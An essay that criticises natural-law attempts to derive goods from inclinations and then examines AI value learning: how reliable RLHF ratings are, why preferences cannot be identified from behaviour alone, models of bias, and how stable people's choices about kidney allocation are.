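The Stoics held that the goal of life is to live according to nature. They thought nature works in plants through unfelt impulses, in animals through impulses and sensation, and in human beings through reason, which is naturally supreme over the rest. One Stoic account of what reason directs people to do was "to live according to nature", which repeats the original claim. Another was "to live virtuously". But the Stoics defined virtue as knowledge of what is good and bad, and held that nothing is good except virtue, so their definition made virtue knowledge of itself.

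The Stoics tried to avoid this result by allowing that some things, such as health, are preferable without being strictly good. This was promising because it gave ordinary impulses some bearing on how to live. But when two preferable things conflicted, the Stoics could only advise people to choose what was reasonable or accorded with nature. Sidgwick admits that he depends on accounts of the early Stoics by opponents and by writers who only half understood them, so some of the confusion may come from those accounts.

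Butler is harder to dismiss, because he sees that neither "any impulse" nor "the strongest impulse" can be the sense of "nature" that guides people. In the sense he defends, human nature is a system in which conscience has authority over every other impulse, however strong that impulse is. In his example, an animal that follows bait into a trap and dies has acted according to its nature, but a man who foresees that a pleasure will ruin him and takes it anyway has acted against his. Refusing the pleasure would also have gone against part of his nature, because it would have frustrated his appetite. So if giving in is the unnatural choice, sensible concern for himself must have rightful authority over appetite, even when appetite is stronger. Butler compares this to the difference between authority and mere power in a government.

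Sidgwick asks where conscience gets its authority. If its rules are simply commands, then everyone's conscience has absolute authority, however ignorant the person. Butler was too cautious to accept that, and elsewhere agreed with Samuel Clarke that moral rules are reasonable in themselves. If they are, conscience is just reason applied to action, and Butler's view becomes the circular one that following nature is reasonable because following reason is natural.

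This criticism seems right if Butler meant to derive moral rules from human nature, but his aim may have been more modest. Part of his sermon answers people who excuse their vices by saying they are only following their nature. He can show that this is a bad excuse without arguing in a circle, but he then relies on conscience for all the moral rules. Even his case for the authority of conscience depends on a moral judgment. He argues that if impulses differed only in strength, people would have to approve equally of murdering a father and of caring for him, which he rightly considers absurd. But readers recognize the absurdity by thinking about murder, not by studying human nature.

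### Aquinas on inclinations

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas starts from the principle that people ought to do and pursue good and avoid evil. By itself this looks like a sham axiom, but he then names particular goods. He claims that reason naturally grasps as good everything human beings are naturally inclined towards. Like all other things, they are inclined to preserve themselves, and like other animals, they are inclined to mate and raise their young. As rational beings, they are also inclined to live in society and to know the truth about God. More specific precepts go with these inclinations, such as avoiding ignorance and not offending the people one has to live with.

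An inclination in this sense is a direction that a thing has because of its nature, rather than a felt desire, as Matchulat (2021) explains in *Thomas Aquinas on Natural Inclinations*. A dog is naturally inclined towards what keeps it alive and well, but it may smell chocolate and want to eat it, although chocolate is bad for dogs. That desire comes from what the dog perceives, and such desires can be for things that only appear good. Natural inclinations, as Aquinas understands them, are always for real goods.

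This makes natural inclinations reliable by definition, but it also makes them hard to identify. The dog goes for the chocolate as eagerly as for its dinner, and its owner knows which is good for it only because vets know what chocolate does to dogs. Telling which human desires are for real goods takes a similar test, but people turned to natural inclinations hoping to find that test.

Aquinas can at least explain why people should trust their natural inclinations, because he believes that God gave them. Sidgwick left room for this answer. Some object that human inclinations came from evolution, but Matchulat defends Aquinas's view by arguing that God can work through natural causes. A kettle boils because the water has reached 100 degrees, and also because someone is making tea, and neither explanation rules out the other. Matchulat concedes, however, that without God, the evolutionary origin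 of the inclinations would make them unreliable guides to what is good. An atheist who accepts this faces something like Street's argument against moral realism.

God's authorship also doesn't show which human inclinations are the natural ones. Aquinas considers the objection that if natural law reflects every part of human nature, it must include bodily appetites. He replies that the inclinations of every part of human nature belong to natural law insofar as reason regulates them. That is sensible, but reason then needs a standard for regulating them. If that standard is natural inclination, the account is again circular in the way Sidgwick described.

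### How people know the basic goods

Natural law philosophers disagree about how people get from inclinations to goods. Mark Murphy describes the main accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002). According to derivationism, people can infer from a study of human nature and its capacities that certain things are good for human beings. According to inclinationism, people persistently pursue things such as life, knowledge and friendship, and when they reflect on this, they grasp without inference that these things are good.

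Derivationism has to deal with David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In *Aquinas, Finnis and Non-naturalism*, Paterson notes that "I ought to do X" follows from "my essence tells me to pursue X" only with the further premise that I ought to pursue whatever my essence tells me to pursue. Murphy calls such premises bridge truths, and replies that Hume's point shows only that natural law theorists need to supply some.

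This gap is a different fault from Sidgwick's circle. Suppose someone argues that people naturally seek company, so company is good. The argument has a gap because it leaves out the premise that whatever people naturally seek is good. A critic then points out that people also seek revenge. If the reply is that revenge cannot be natural because it is bad, the argument no longer has a gap, but it has become circular, because the person arguing now has to know what is good to find out what is natural.

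Derivationism also seems to make moral knowledge too difficult. Aquinas thought that everyone knows the basic goods, and Matchulat doubts that medieval peasants worked them out from a theory of human nature or by looking inward and treating their own inclinations as data. On his account, inclinations direct people's attention and make certain things look attractive, whether or not people notice the inclinations. A mother who hears her child coughing sees that the child needs help without first observing that she tends to look after children.

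Matchulat concludes that the mother's belief is justified because her inclinations reliably direct her towards real goods, whether or not she knows it. This is a plausible account of the mother, but it is less useful to an engineer who records her inclinations from outside. The engineer needs a reason to think the inclinations are reliable, and the reason Matchulat finds in Aquinas is that God gave them.

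### Power and prestige

If inclinations lead people to recognise what is good, they should lead people to recognise power and prestige as good, since, as Murphy notes, people pursue these at least as much as beauty or theoretical knowledge. Yet natural law theorists list beauty and knowledge as basic goods and leave out power and prestige, though Aristotle seems to have included them. John Finnis's 1980 list contains life, knowledge, aesthetic appreciation, play, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Surprisingly, most of the lists also omit the avoidance of pain. The theorists must be choosing among inclinations by some standard besides how strong or widespread they are.

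Finnis and Germain Grisez hold that people choose by grasping the basic goods directly. In *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, Grisez (1965) argues that Aquinas treated these goods as self-evident and did not derive them from human nature. Inclinations still matter, because nobody can act for an end that does not attract them, but reason does not simply accept every inclination. Grisez also denies that the principles of practical reason are tautologies. "Stealing is wrong" would be a tautology if "stealing" meant taking property unjustly, and he agrees that such statements cannot be the starting points of ethics.

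Grisez does admit to one circle, in which Aquinas explains what an end is by referring to good, and what good is by referring to ends. He calls this harmless because Aquinas is clarifying two ideas, not proving anything. That is a fair defence of the definitions, but it wouldn't help someone who used such a circle to justify keeping one inclination and rejecting another.

Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, look for the basic goods by asking someone why she is doing something, then why she wants that, until she gives a reason that needs no further reason. A woman who enters a contest to win has not yet reached a basic good, because people want to win for the sake of something else, such as using the prize or showing what they can do. Grisez and colleagues could treat power and prestige in the same way, and many people do want power for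 what they can do with it. But a man who says that he just likes it when people look up to him has also come to the end of his reasons. Grisez and colleagues could reply that he is acting on a feeling and not on a reason, but to say so they must already have decided that prestige is not worth wanting for itself.

This approach escapes Sidgwick's circle because it never defines the good as what is natural, but it also means that inclinations no longer justify anything. John Haldane once argued that the view amounts to a form of intuitionism, according to *Knowing the Natural Law* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Grisez and colleagues reply that their principles are not "insights unrelated to data", but an insight can be related to data without following from them. Two people who disagree about whether prestige is a basic good are in the same position as two intuitionists who disagree about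 an axiom. Paterson thinks Finnis is right not to derive ethics from facts about human nature, but wrong to find this view in Aquinas, for whom knowing what to do depends on knowing what is the case.

Murphy suggests accepting both derivation and direct insight, so that each can correct the other. Suppose a philosopher grasps directly that friendship and knowledge are good. She notices that both exercise distinctively human abilities, and proposes as a bridge truth that exercising such abilities is good. Prestige consists in what other people think and doesn't exercise any ability, so she now has a principled reason to leave it off her list. Power is harder to exclude, because running an empire exercises many abilities. She must either refine her theory or accept that power is good.

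Her reasoning is circular in a way, since she uses her insights to support the theory and the theory to correct her insights. But this circularity is harmless, like that of a crossword, where crossing answers can reasonably support each other because each also has its own clue. The Stoics, as Sidgwick describes them, explained "natural" by "reasonable" and "reasonable" by "natural" without explaining either independently. Murphy's method works if the insights have some credibility of their own, and it seems the best of these replies for someone who does not want to rely on God. It is also a version of reflective equilibrium, so anyone who uses it must be willing to overrule some inclinations and cannot treat them as fixed data.

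Stephen Brock, in *The Light That Binds* (2020), doubts that the objection about power and prestige is strong. He warns against confusing natural law with the prerational drives that people share with animals. According to Thomistica's *That Binding Yet Kindly Light*, he also thinks that natural law gets its force from its truth and not only from God's command. If prerational drives don't count, a craving for prestige counts against natural law only if it is more than such a drive. But then people must be able to recognise a rational inclination before they can learn anything from it. Brock believes that God gave human reason the light to do this, but someone who does not share that belief still has to answer Sidgwick's objection.

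### Values and biases in recorded behaviour

An engineer who tries to learn values from what people do has the nurse's problem on a large scale. Suppose a hospital's records show doctors spending more time with patients who are in severe pain, and also with patients who are well dressed. The engineer wants her appointment system to learn the first tendency and ignore the second, so she classes the first as a value and the second as a bias. But both are patterns in the same behaviour, and nothing in the records marks either as a mistake. She suspects that more records would not help, and a formal result about inferring values from behaviour supports her suspicion.

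She might look for a statistical test to sort the tendencies, but several obvious tests rely on definitions that Sidgwick rejected. She could keep the tendencies that most doctors share, but as many doctors may notice a patient's clothes as notice the patient's pain. She could keep the reactions doctors had before medical school, but they may have learned there to take a quiet patient's pain seriously. Removing everything that culture has taught them would remove that lesson too. She could also measure how doctors' behaviour has changed over twenty years and build in that trend, but behaviour can change for the worse.

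A program can run any of these tests without making a moral judgment, but the designer must make one to decide which test to trust. If a test kept the attention to clothes and threw out the attention to pain, she would reject it. People who choose ideal conditions for moral judgment by checking that those conditions produce the right verdicts risk similar circularity.

The designer may still be right to filter her data. Her judgment that clothes should not affect medical care is about as secure as moral judgments get, and she can defend it openly. But she would be wrong to treat the trained system as independent support for it. If she removes the effect of clothes from the records and then finds that the system ignores how patients dress, she has learned only that her filter worked. If she had removed the effect of pain instead, the system would have learned to ignore pain.

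## Telling a value from a mistake or an empty answer

The argument for fixed data assumes that people's moral judgments express what they value. Suppose four participants in a kidney survey compare a 30-year-old who drinks heavily with a 70-year-old who hardly drinks, and all four choose the 30-year-old. Ana has believed for years that the young should come first. Ben had never thought about it, noticed the ages first, and would have chosen differently if he had noticed the drinking first. Carla has no view and clicked on someone to continue the survey. Dev meant to choose the 70-year-old but misread the screen.

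The data file contains four identical rows. Ana's row is evidence of a settled value, and Ben's of a preference he constructed while answering. Carla's is a non-attitude, an answer with no settled view behind it. Dev's is a slip, and an engineer who knew that would count it as a choice of the other patient.

Empty answers and slips can change which option wins if they favour one side. Suppose that 60 of 100 participants have a view, with 33 favouring the younger patient and 27 the older, and that the other 40 have none. If those 40 split evenly, the younger patient still wins, 53 to 47, though by a smaller percentage margin than among those with a view. If all 40 click on the patient shown on the left, and that is the older one, the older patient wins 67 to 33.

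### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse made non-attitudes a central problem for survey research in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many people's answers changed. On one question, about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people's opinions had been drifting, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority held a firm opinion throughout and that the rest answered more or less at random.

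People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, suggests that people do this because they want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that Converse had blamed respondents for the faults of the questions. If a question is vague, a person with a steady opinion may understand it one way in 1956 and another way in 1958. Opinions looked much more stable once Achen allowed for this kind of error in his estimates. His objection matters for moral surveys too, because we can't tell from a changed answer alone whether the person lacks a view or the question is bad.

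### Preferences constructed while answering

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different problem in 1971 by asking people about pairs of bets. One bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. Another gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth to them.

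Most of the reversals went in the same direction, so these people were not answering at random. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the amount. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott found the effect again in 1979 with real money at stake, though they had suspected that it came from careless experiments. Slovic later argued that people often have no complete ranking of the options, so they form a preference when asked, and the way they are asked affects which preference they form.

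John Zaller described political opinions in a similar way in 1992. On his account, people hold a mixture of considerations and answer from whichever ones are on their minds. Suppose that six of Ben's ten thoughts about kidneys favour the younger patient and four favour the lighter drinker. If he answers from one thought at random, he picks the younger patient 60 percent of the time. If he draws three at random, allowing repeats, and goes with the majority, the figure rises to about 65 percent. If the previous question was about alcohol, he may pick the younger patient well under 60 percent of the time.

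An engineer can still learn something about Ben's values from a constructed preference, because the thoughts he draws on are his own. A constructed preference can also be a good moral judgment, since anyone who thinks carefully about a new kind of case has to construct an answer, and McMahan's account of intuition allows for this. But one answer from Ben shows only what he thought at the time, and a system that must fit that answer treats whatever was on his mind as his settled view.

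### Ratings of chatbot answers

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In the 2026 paper *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Bijean Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have worked hard on how to combine these ratings but have rarely asked whether they express preferences at all.

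They divide ratings into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences, which may still be half-formed. An artifact can occur when a rater misreads an answer or misunderstands the task, as Dev did. The team thinks non-attitudes and artifacts carry no information about a rater's values, and constructed preferences carry some.

The team searched PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, for people who had rated the same thing more than once. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The team classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. One person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or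 evasive. A single rater gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words.

The team chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on the team's reading of each case. All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or factual questions, and none of the four cases about contested values was among them. But the team looked for non-attitudes mainly where it couldn't think of a preference that a rating might express. Anyone can imagine a preference about who should get a kidney, so this rule would rarely detect an empty answer to a moral question. Yet Converse's respondents gave empty answers to questions on which other people had firm opinions.

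Evidence closer to morality comes from PluriHarms, another public collection, in which people rate how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. The team compared each person's ratings of three pairs of requests that it judged equivalent. About 71 percent of the paired ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but about 17 percent differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

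Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests, so their answers did more than add random noise. The new verdicts weren't necessarily better, since a rater with a stable prejudice would easily pass a consistency filter. The team leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

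*Position* recommends building checks into the collection of ratings. Researchers can show some items again in a later session, reword others, swap the order of the options, and ask several questions about the same value. They can save money by checking only a small part of the data. These checks will miss a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", so the paper also suggests interviewing raters about how they understand the question.

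Ghafouri's team accepts that many ratings rest on stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better than another. Even in PluriHarms, most people's ratings varied less within a topic than across randomly chosen requests, which suggests that raters were responding to the content.

### One choice with three explanations

Ana would pass all these checks, because she chooses the younger patient whenever anyone asks, in any wording and any order. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even behaviour this consistent is not enough on its own to conclude that she values giving kidneys to the young.

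They describe a person by two things that nobody can observe directly. One is a reward function, R, which scores how good each action is by the person's own values. The other is a planner, p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), which is what the person does in each situation. Many pairs of p and R produce the same π, just as many pairs of numbers add up to ten.

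Three of the pairs that fit Ana's choice are these:

| How Ana plans | Reward for choosing the 30-year-old | Reward for choosing the 70-year-old | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | The 30-year-old |
| She picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | The 30-year-old |
| She picks the 30-year-old whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | The 30-year-old |

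On the anti-rational reading, Ana wants the older patient to have the kidney and reliably does the opposite. The same reversal works for any planner p, including a realistic one that gets tired and forgets things. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Given the reward −R, the two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Ana would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because what she says is also part of her behaviour, and an anti-rational Ana would say that she cares about the young.

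All three readings predict Ana's choices perfectly, so an engineer can't tell them apart by testing a system on held-out answers. But the choice of reading matters once a system acts for her. A system that accepts the rational reading gives kidneys to younger patients, while one that accepts the anti-rational reading, and competently pursues what it takes to be her values, gives them to older patients.

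### Why simplicity does not help

The anti-rational reading is absurd, and one would expect Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the data, to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

Suppose Ana picks the younger patient all morning, but late in the afternoon, when she is tired, she picks whoever is at the top of the list. A sensible observer would say that she values youth and makes mistakes when she is tired. According to one argument, choosing the simplest explanation of her behavior will not lead an observer to this reading.

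1. Any reading that fits must generate all of Ana's choices, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the choices.
2. An observer can take that shortest program and add two short instructions: Ana always picks the highest reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the program has her do and 0 for anything else. This reading fits, and it is barely longer than the minimum.
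3. The observer could instead add that Ana follows the program regardless of reward, and that every reward is 0. This reading is also barely longer than the minimum.
4. The sensible reading must also specify which of Ana's choices are mistakes and how serious they are, so it is probably longer.
5. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the sensible reading adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't separate it from its opposite.

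With invented numbers, the program for Ana's choices might take 1,000 lines, the two readings built directly from it 1,005 each, the sensible reading 1,200, and its opposite 1,202. If we prefer the simplest reading, the first two tie. One is that Ana never makes a mistake, because she values youth in the morning and the top of the list in the afternoon. The other is that she values nothing and acts from habit.

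Armstrong and Mindermann prove every step except the claim that the sensible reading is longer. They support that claim by noting that human biases are intricate and that nobody has found a simple theory of them despite a long search. The other steps hold for any programming language that can express the added instructions briefly. Even if the sensible reading is not longer, it can at best tie with the others, so simplicity still would not pick it out.

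### What the result leaves open

Ana may still have values, and others may still be able to learn them. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair", because an engineer can add assumptions about how people's choices relate to their values. An engineer who assumes that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want can reject the anti-rational reading. If she also assumes that tiredness causes mistakes, she can discount Ana's afternoon choices. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree about what somebody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and compare the need for them with Hume's point about "is" and "ought", which is also a problem for deriving goods from natural inclinations.

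Observing how a person reaches a decision might reveal some of what her behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine another woman, Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and think she has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. If an observer could see that she was calculating from the cards, the first explanation would seem much more likely. But the observer would need to know which processes in her brain are estimates and which are goals, and that takes further assumptions.

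### Models of people who make mistakes

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick what they value more and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The Bradley–Terry model of the kidney choices has this form. The assumption works well for random slips, but many human mistakes are systematic. For example, it implies that a man who smokes every day and wishes he didn't values smoking highly.

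Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model of people who have false beliefs and give in to temptation. They modeled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's present value is its full value divided by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, then changes their mind on day 30 and takes the $100.

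In their main example, someone looking for lunch goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the café trip, the person takes a longer route that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model that allows only random mistakes infers a preference for doughnuts. The model with temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person really prefers the café and took the detour to avoid temptation.

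The team tested this by showing 50 people the same three trips, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so this is hardly a clear majority. The test also compares the model with people's opinions about what someone else wants, so a model that passes shares people's assumptions, whether or not they are correct. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

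More recent models allow for other kinds of error. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and separately estimates how much attention a person pays to each feature of a task. If a person's demonstrations vary a lot on one feature, the robot treats those demonstrations as weak evidence of how much the feature matters to that person. A kidney survey could do the same for participants who skim a patient's medical history, though its designers would have to decide when inconsistent answers show inattention and when they show real doubt.

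People may also be finding out what they want as they choose, like someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that what an observer can infer about such a person depends on the assumed model of learning. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, he can learn which option is best for her but has no guarantee of learning how much better it is. If he assumes that she is noisily rational and that her estimates of the rewards become accurate, he can also recover the sizes of the differences, up to a fixed baseline.

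The extra information comes from the participant's mistakes, because under noisy rationality mistakes become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. Suppose she picks the younger patient nine times out of ten once she has finished learning. The odds are 9 to 1, so the difference in value is ln 9 (about 2.2) divided by β, a number that measures how reliably she chooses what she values. The difference is 2.2 if β is 1 and 1.1 if β is 2. The observer can't tell from her choices which β is right, so the observer has to assume one.

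*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lets β vary from one rating to the next. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias affected the rating, and the training program then sets β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))), where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β changes around θ. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a rating with D = 0.1 gets a β of about 0.98 and counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.9 gets about 0.02 and hardly counts.

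They tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, using simulated ratings in which the biased answer won three times out of four. On the larger set of questions, the model trained with varying β gave the unbiased answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training and under 2 percent after training with a fixed β. The gains depended heavily on the language model used as the judge, exceeding 80 percentage points for biases it detected reliably and almost disappearing for those it could barely detect.

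For some biases, the judge tended to mark the sounder answer as the biased one. The team used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases, and reversed the judge's scores for those biases. The researchers had to supply labels because they could not tell from the judge's scores alone which end of the scale was the mistake. This is a small practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

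### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Few people would dispute some of those labels. In one well-known test, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This violates probability theory, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a designer who discounts the answer isn't imposing her own values.

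In cases of temptation, the person himself judges his behavior to be a mistake. The smoker regards his smoking as a failure, so a system that helped him stop would serve an aim he already has. But people's opinions of their own mistakes can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about whether a choice between gambles was rational, and some of them changed their minds. A designer who relies on a person's own view must decide whether to use the view from before or after the argument.

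Moral cases often lack both kinds of support. Suppose a participant would save one patient from her own town before two patients from far away. One designer sees this as loyalty, a value, and another sees it as a bias towards people nearby. Probability theory supports neither view. The participant may say she stands by her choice, but a man who puts patients of his own race first might say the same. As with the doctors who spent more time with well-dressed patients, only a moral judgment can settle whether this is a value or a bias.

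Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that bias can hide. They admit that a system that overrules what people say risks being paternalistic, but reply that they intervene only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This is a reasonable defence in the Linda case. In the case of distance, though, psychology can establish only that it affects people's moral choices, and the two designers already agree that it does.

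Using no model of error also involves an assumption about how answers relate to values. A system that must fit every label assumes that every answer expresses a value, which is plainly false, since Dev's answer was a slip and Carla's was empty. Once designers let the system discount answers that are probably mistakes, the labels are no longer fixed data. The designers should then state their assumptions about error openly, so that the people whose answers the system discounts can object.

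## Whether people give the same answer twice

The argument for fixed data also assumes that people give the same moral judgments when asked again. Ghafouri's team recommends repeating questions to check ratings of chatbot answers, and psychologists have long checked their questionnaires this way. Large changes in a person's answers within a short time suggest that the questions are an unreliable measure of that person's moral views.

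Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that people object if someone calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next without any reason for the change, though they don't mind if a diner switches from pasta to pizza. If answers to a survey about who should get a kidney change like this, who gets it may depend on the day of the survey.

### Measuring stability

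In a test–retest check, researchers ask the same people the same questions on two or more occasions. They often report the result as a correlation, which is 1 if the first answers predict the second perfectly and 0 if they don't predict them at all. Psychologists often consider anything above 0.7 adequate, though Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that this is only a convention. A correlation doesn't show how many people switched sides, so researchers studying kidney choices count the switches directly.

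They use a measure called response stability. For each repeated pair of patients, it is the number of times a participant made her more common choice, divided by the number of times she saw the pair. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80 percent stable and 20 percent unstable. The lowest possible score is 50 percent, because one of the two patients must get at least half of the choices.

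Response stability covers only the questions that researchers repeat. To use the other answers as well, they fit a separate statistical model to each of a participant's sessions, then check how often two of these models choose the same patient across a large set of pairs. Two models that chose at random would still agree about half the time, so Keswani and colleagues correct for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

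Suppose the models for a woman's Monday and Thursday sessions agree on 80 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance. Her model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. It would be 1 if the models always agreed and 0 if they agreed only as often as expected by chance.

### Two studies of kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which were repeated in every session. The team shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make people less likely to recognise the repeats. After dropping everyone who gave fewer than 300 answers, the team had 19 of 30 people left in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

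Three of the repeated pairs in each study were easy. Almost everyone chose the same patient, and average stability was about 99 percent. The other three were meant to be controversial. In one, patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years and could work 10 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years and could work 30 hours, but is overweight. Participants in the second study chose A 63 percent of the time, and their average stability on this pair was 85.8 percent. On the other two controversial pairs it was 86.4 and 87.9 percent.

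In the first study, only one pair divided people enough to count as controversial, and stability on it was 89.7 percent. The average instability on the controversial pairs was therefore about 10 to 14 percent, a little less than the 10 to 18 percent reported in the paper's abstract. Individuals varied much more than these averages suggest. Some split their choices evenly on a controversial pair, while others always made the same choice, but only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs.

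The team also compared models fitted to different sessions, without correcting for chance. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of all possible pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4 percent. This gap of about six points makes people look less consistent than they are, because the team fitted each within-person model to a single session but each between-person model to all of a participant's sessions. The within-person models therefore had far less data and more random error.

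The team accounted for some of this error by simulating participants who followed a strict rule: the kidney went to whoever had waited longer, or if the waits were equal, to whoever had more elderly dependents, and so on. These participants were perfectly consistent, but models fitted to their separate sessions agreed only 88.6 percent of the time. So roughly 11 percentage points of the disagreement between a real person's models could come from the fitting, and about 9 from the person. This division is rough because a strict rule may be easier to learn than the way a real person weighs patients.

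Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with more people. Of their 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and they analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions. Of these, 318 completed at least four sessions and 132 all five. Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The patients differed in eight features, including child dependents, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the transplant.

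Average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 percent across pairs. It was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and clearly higher when the features were evenly divided. The team also estimated how difficult each pair was for each participant by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that participant's other answers and calculating how close the two patients' scores were. Answers were less stable when the scores were closer. Boerstler and colleagues had found the same pattern in their controversial pairs.

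The team split participants at the median on both measures. Both the answers and the models were relatively stable for 147 people, and neither was for 153. Another 49 people had stable answers but unstable models, and 55 had the reverse. Neural networks trained separately on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everybody's choices, the gap was 5 points. A system that learns from these surveys will therefore be much less accurate for some people than for others, even if its average accuracy looks good.

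About two thirds of the people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions. Those who came back were probably more conscientious than the rest, so answers from a one-off survey, which also includes people who wouldn't return, may be less stable than these studies found.

### What 86 percent stability means

An average stability of 86 percent allows a lot of disagreement between two surveys. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. If researchers ask her the same question in March and again in April, her answers will differ if exactly one of them is her usual answer. The probability of that is 0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24 percent.

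How often people in a group give different answers when asked twice depends on how stability varies within the group. If half the participants never change their answer and the other half give their usual one 72 percent of the time, average stability is 86 percent. The less stable half will give two different answers about 40 percent of the time, which makes the rate for the whole group about 20 percent.

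People who answer at random also get surprisingly high scores. Consider someone who flips a coin each time she sees a pair, and who sees it six times. There are 64 equally likely sequences of answers. In 20 of them she chooses each patient three times, in 30 she splits four to two, in 12 she splits five to one, and in 2 she always chooses the same patient. The average size of her larger pile is

(20 × 3 + 30 × 4 + 12 × 5 + 2 × 6) / 64 = 3.94 out of 6, or about 66 percent.

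So she seems to have a usual answer even though she has no view. With ten presentations her expected score falls to about 62 percent, and with twenty to about 59 percent. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people saw each repeated pair six times if they completed three sessions and ten times if they completed five. Pure guessing would therefore produce an expected instability of 34 to 38 percent, not 50. The average instability of 20 percent on the hardest pairs is more than half of that.

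Instability also limits how often people can be right. Suppose one of the two patients ought to get the kidney. A participant who is 86 percent stable is right 86 percent of the time if her usual answer is correct, and 14 percent of the time if it isn't. No participant's accuracy can exceed her stability, so a group's average accuracy can't exceed its average stability. This limit holds even if the right answer for each participant is whatever her own values imply, provided her values don't change between sessions. It doesn't apply if both choices are equally good, because then switching between them isn't a mistake.

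Disagreement between people can limit the share of correct answers more than instability does. If there is one right answer for everyone, at most 63 percent of answers can be right on the pair where participants chose patient A 63 percent of the time, even though average stability was almost 86 percent.
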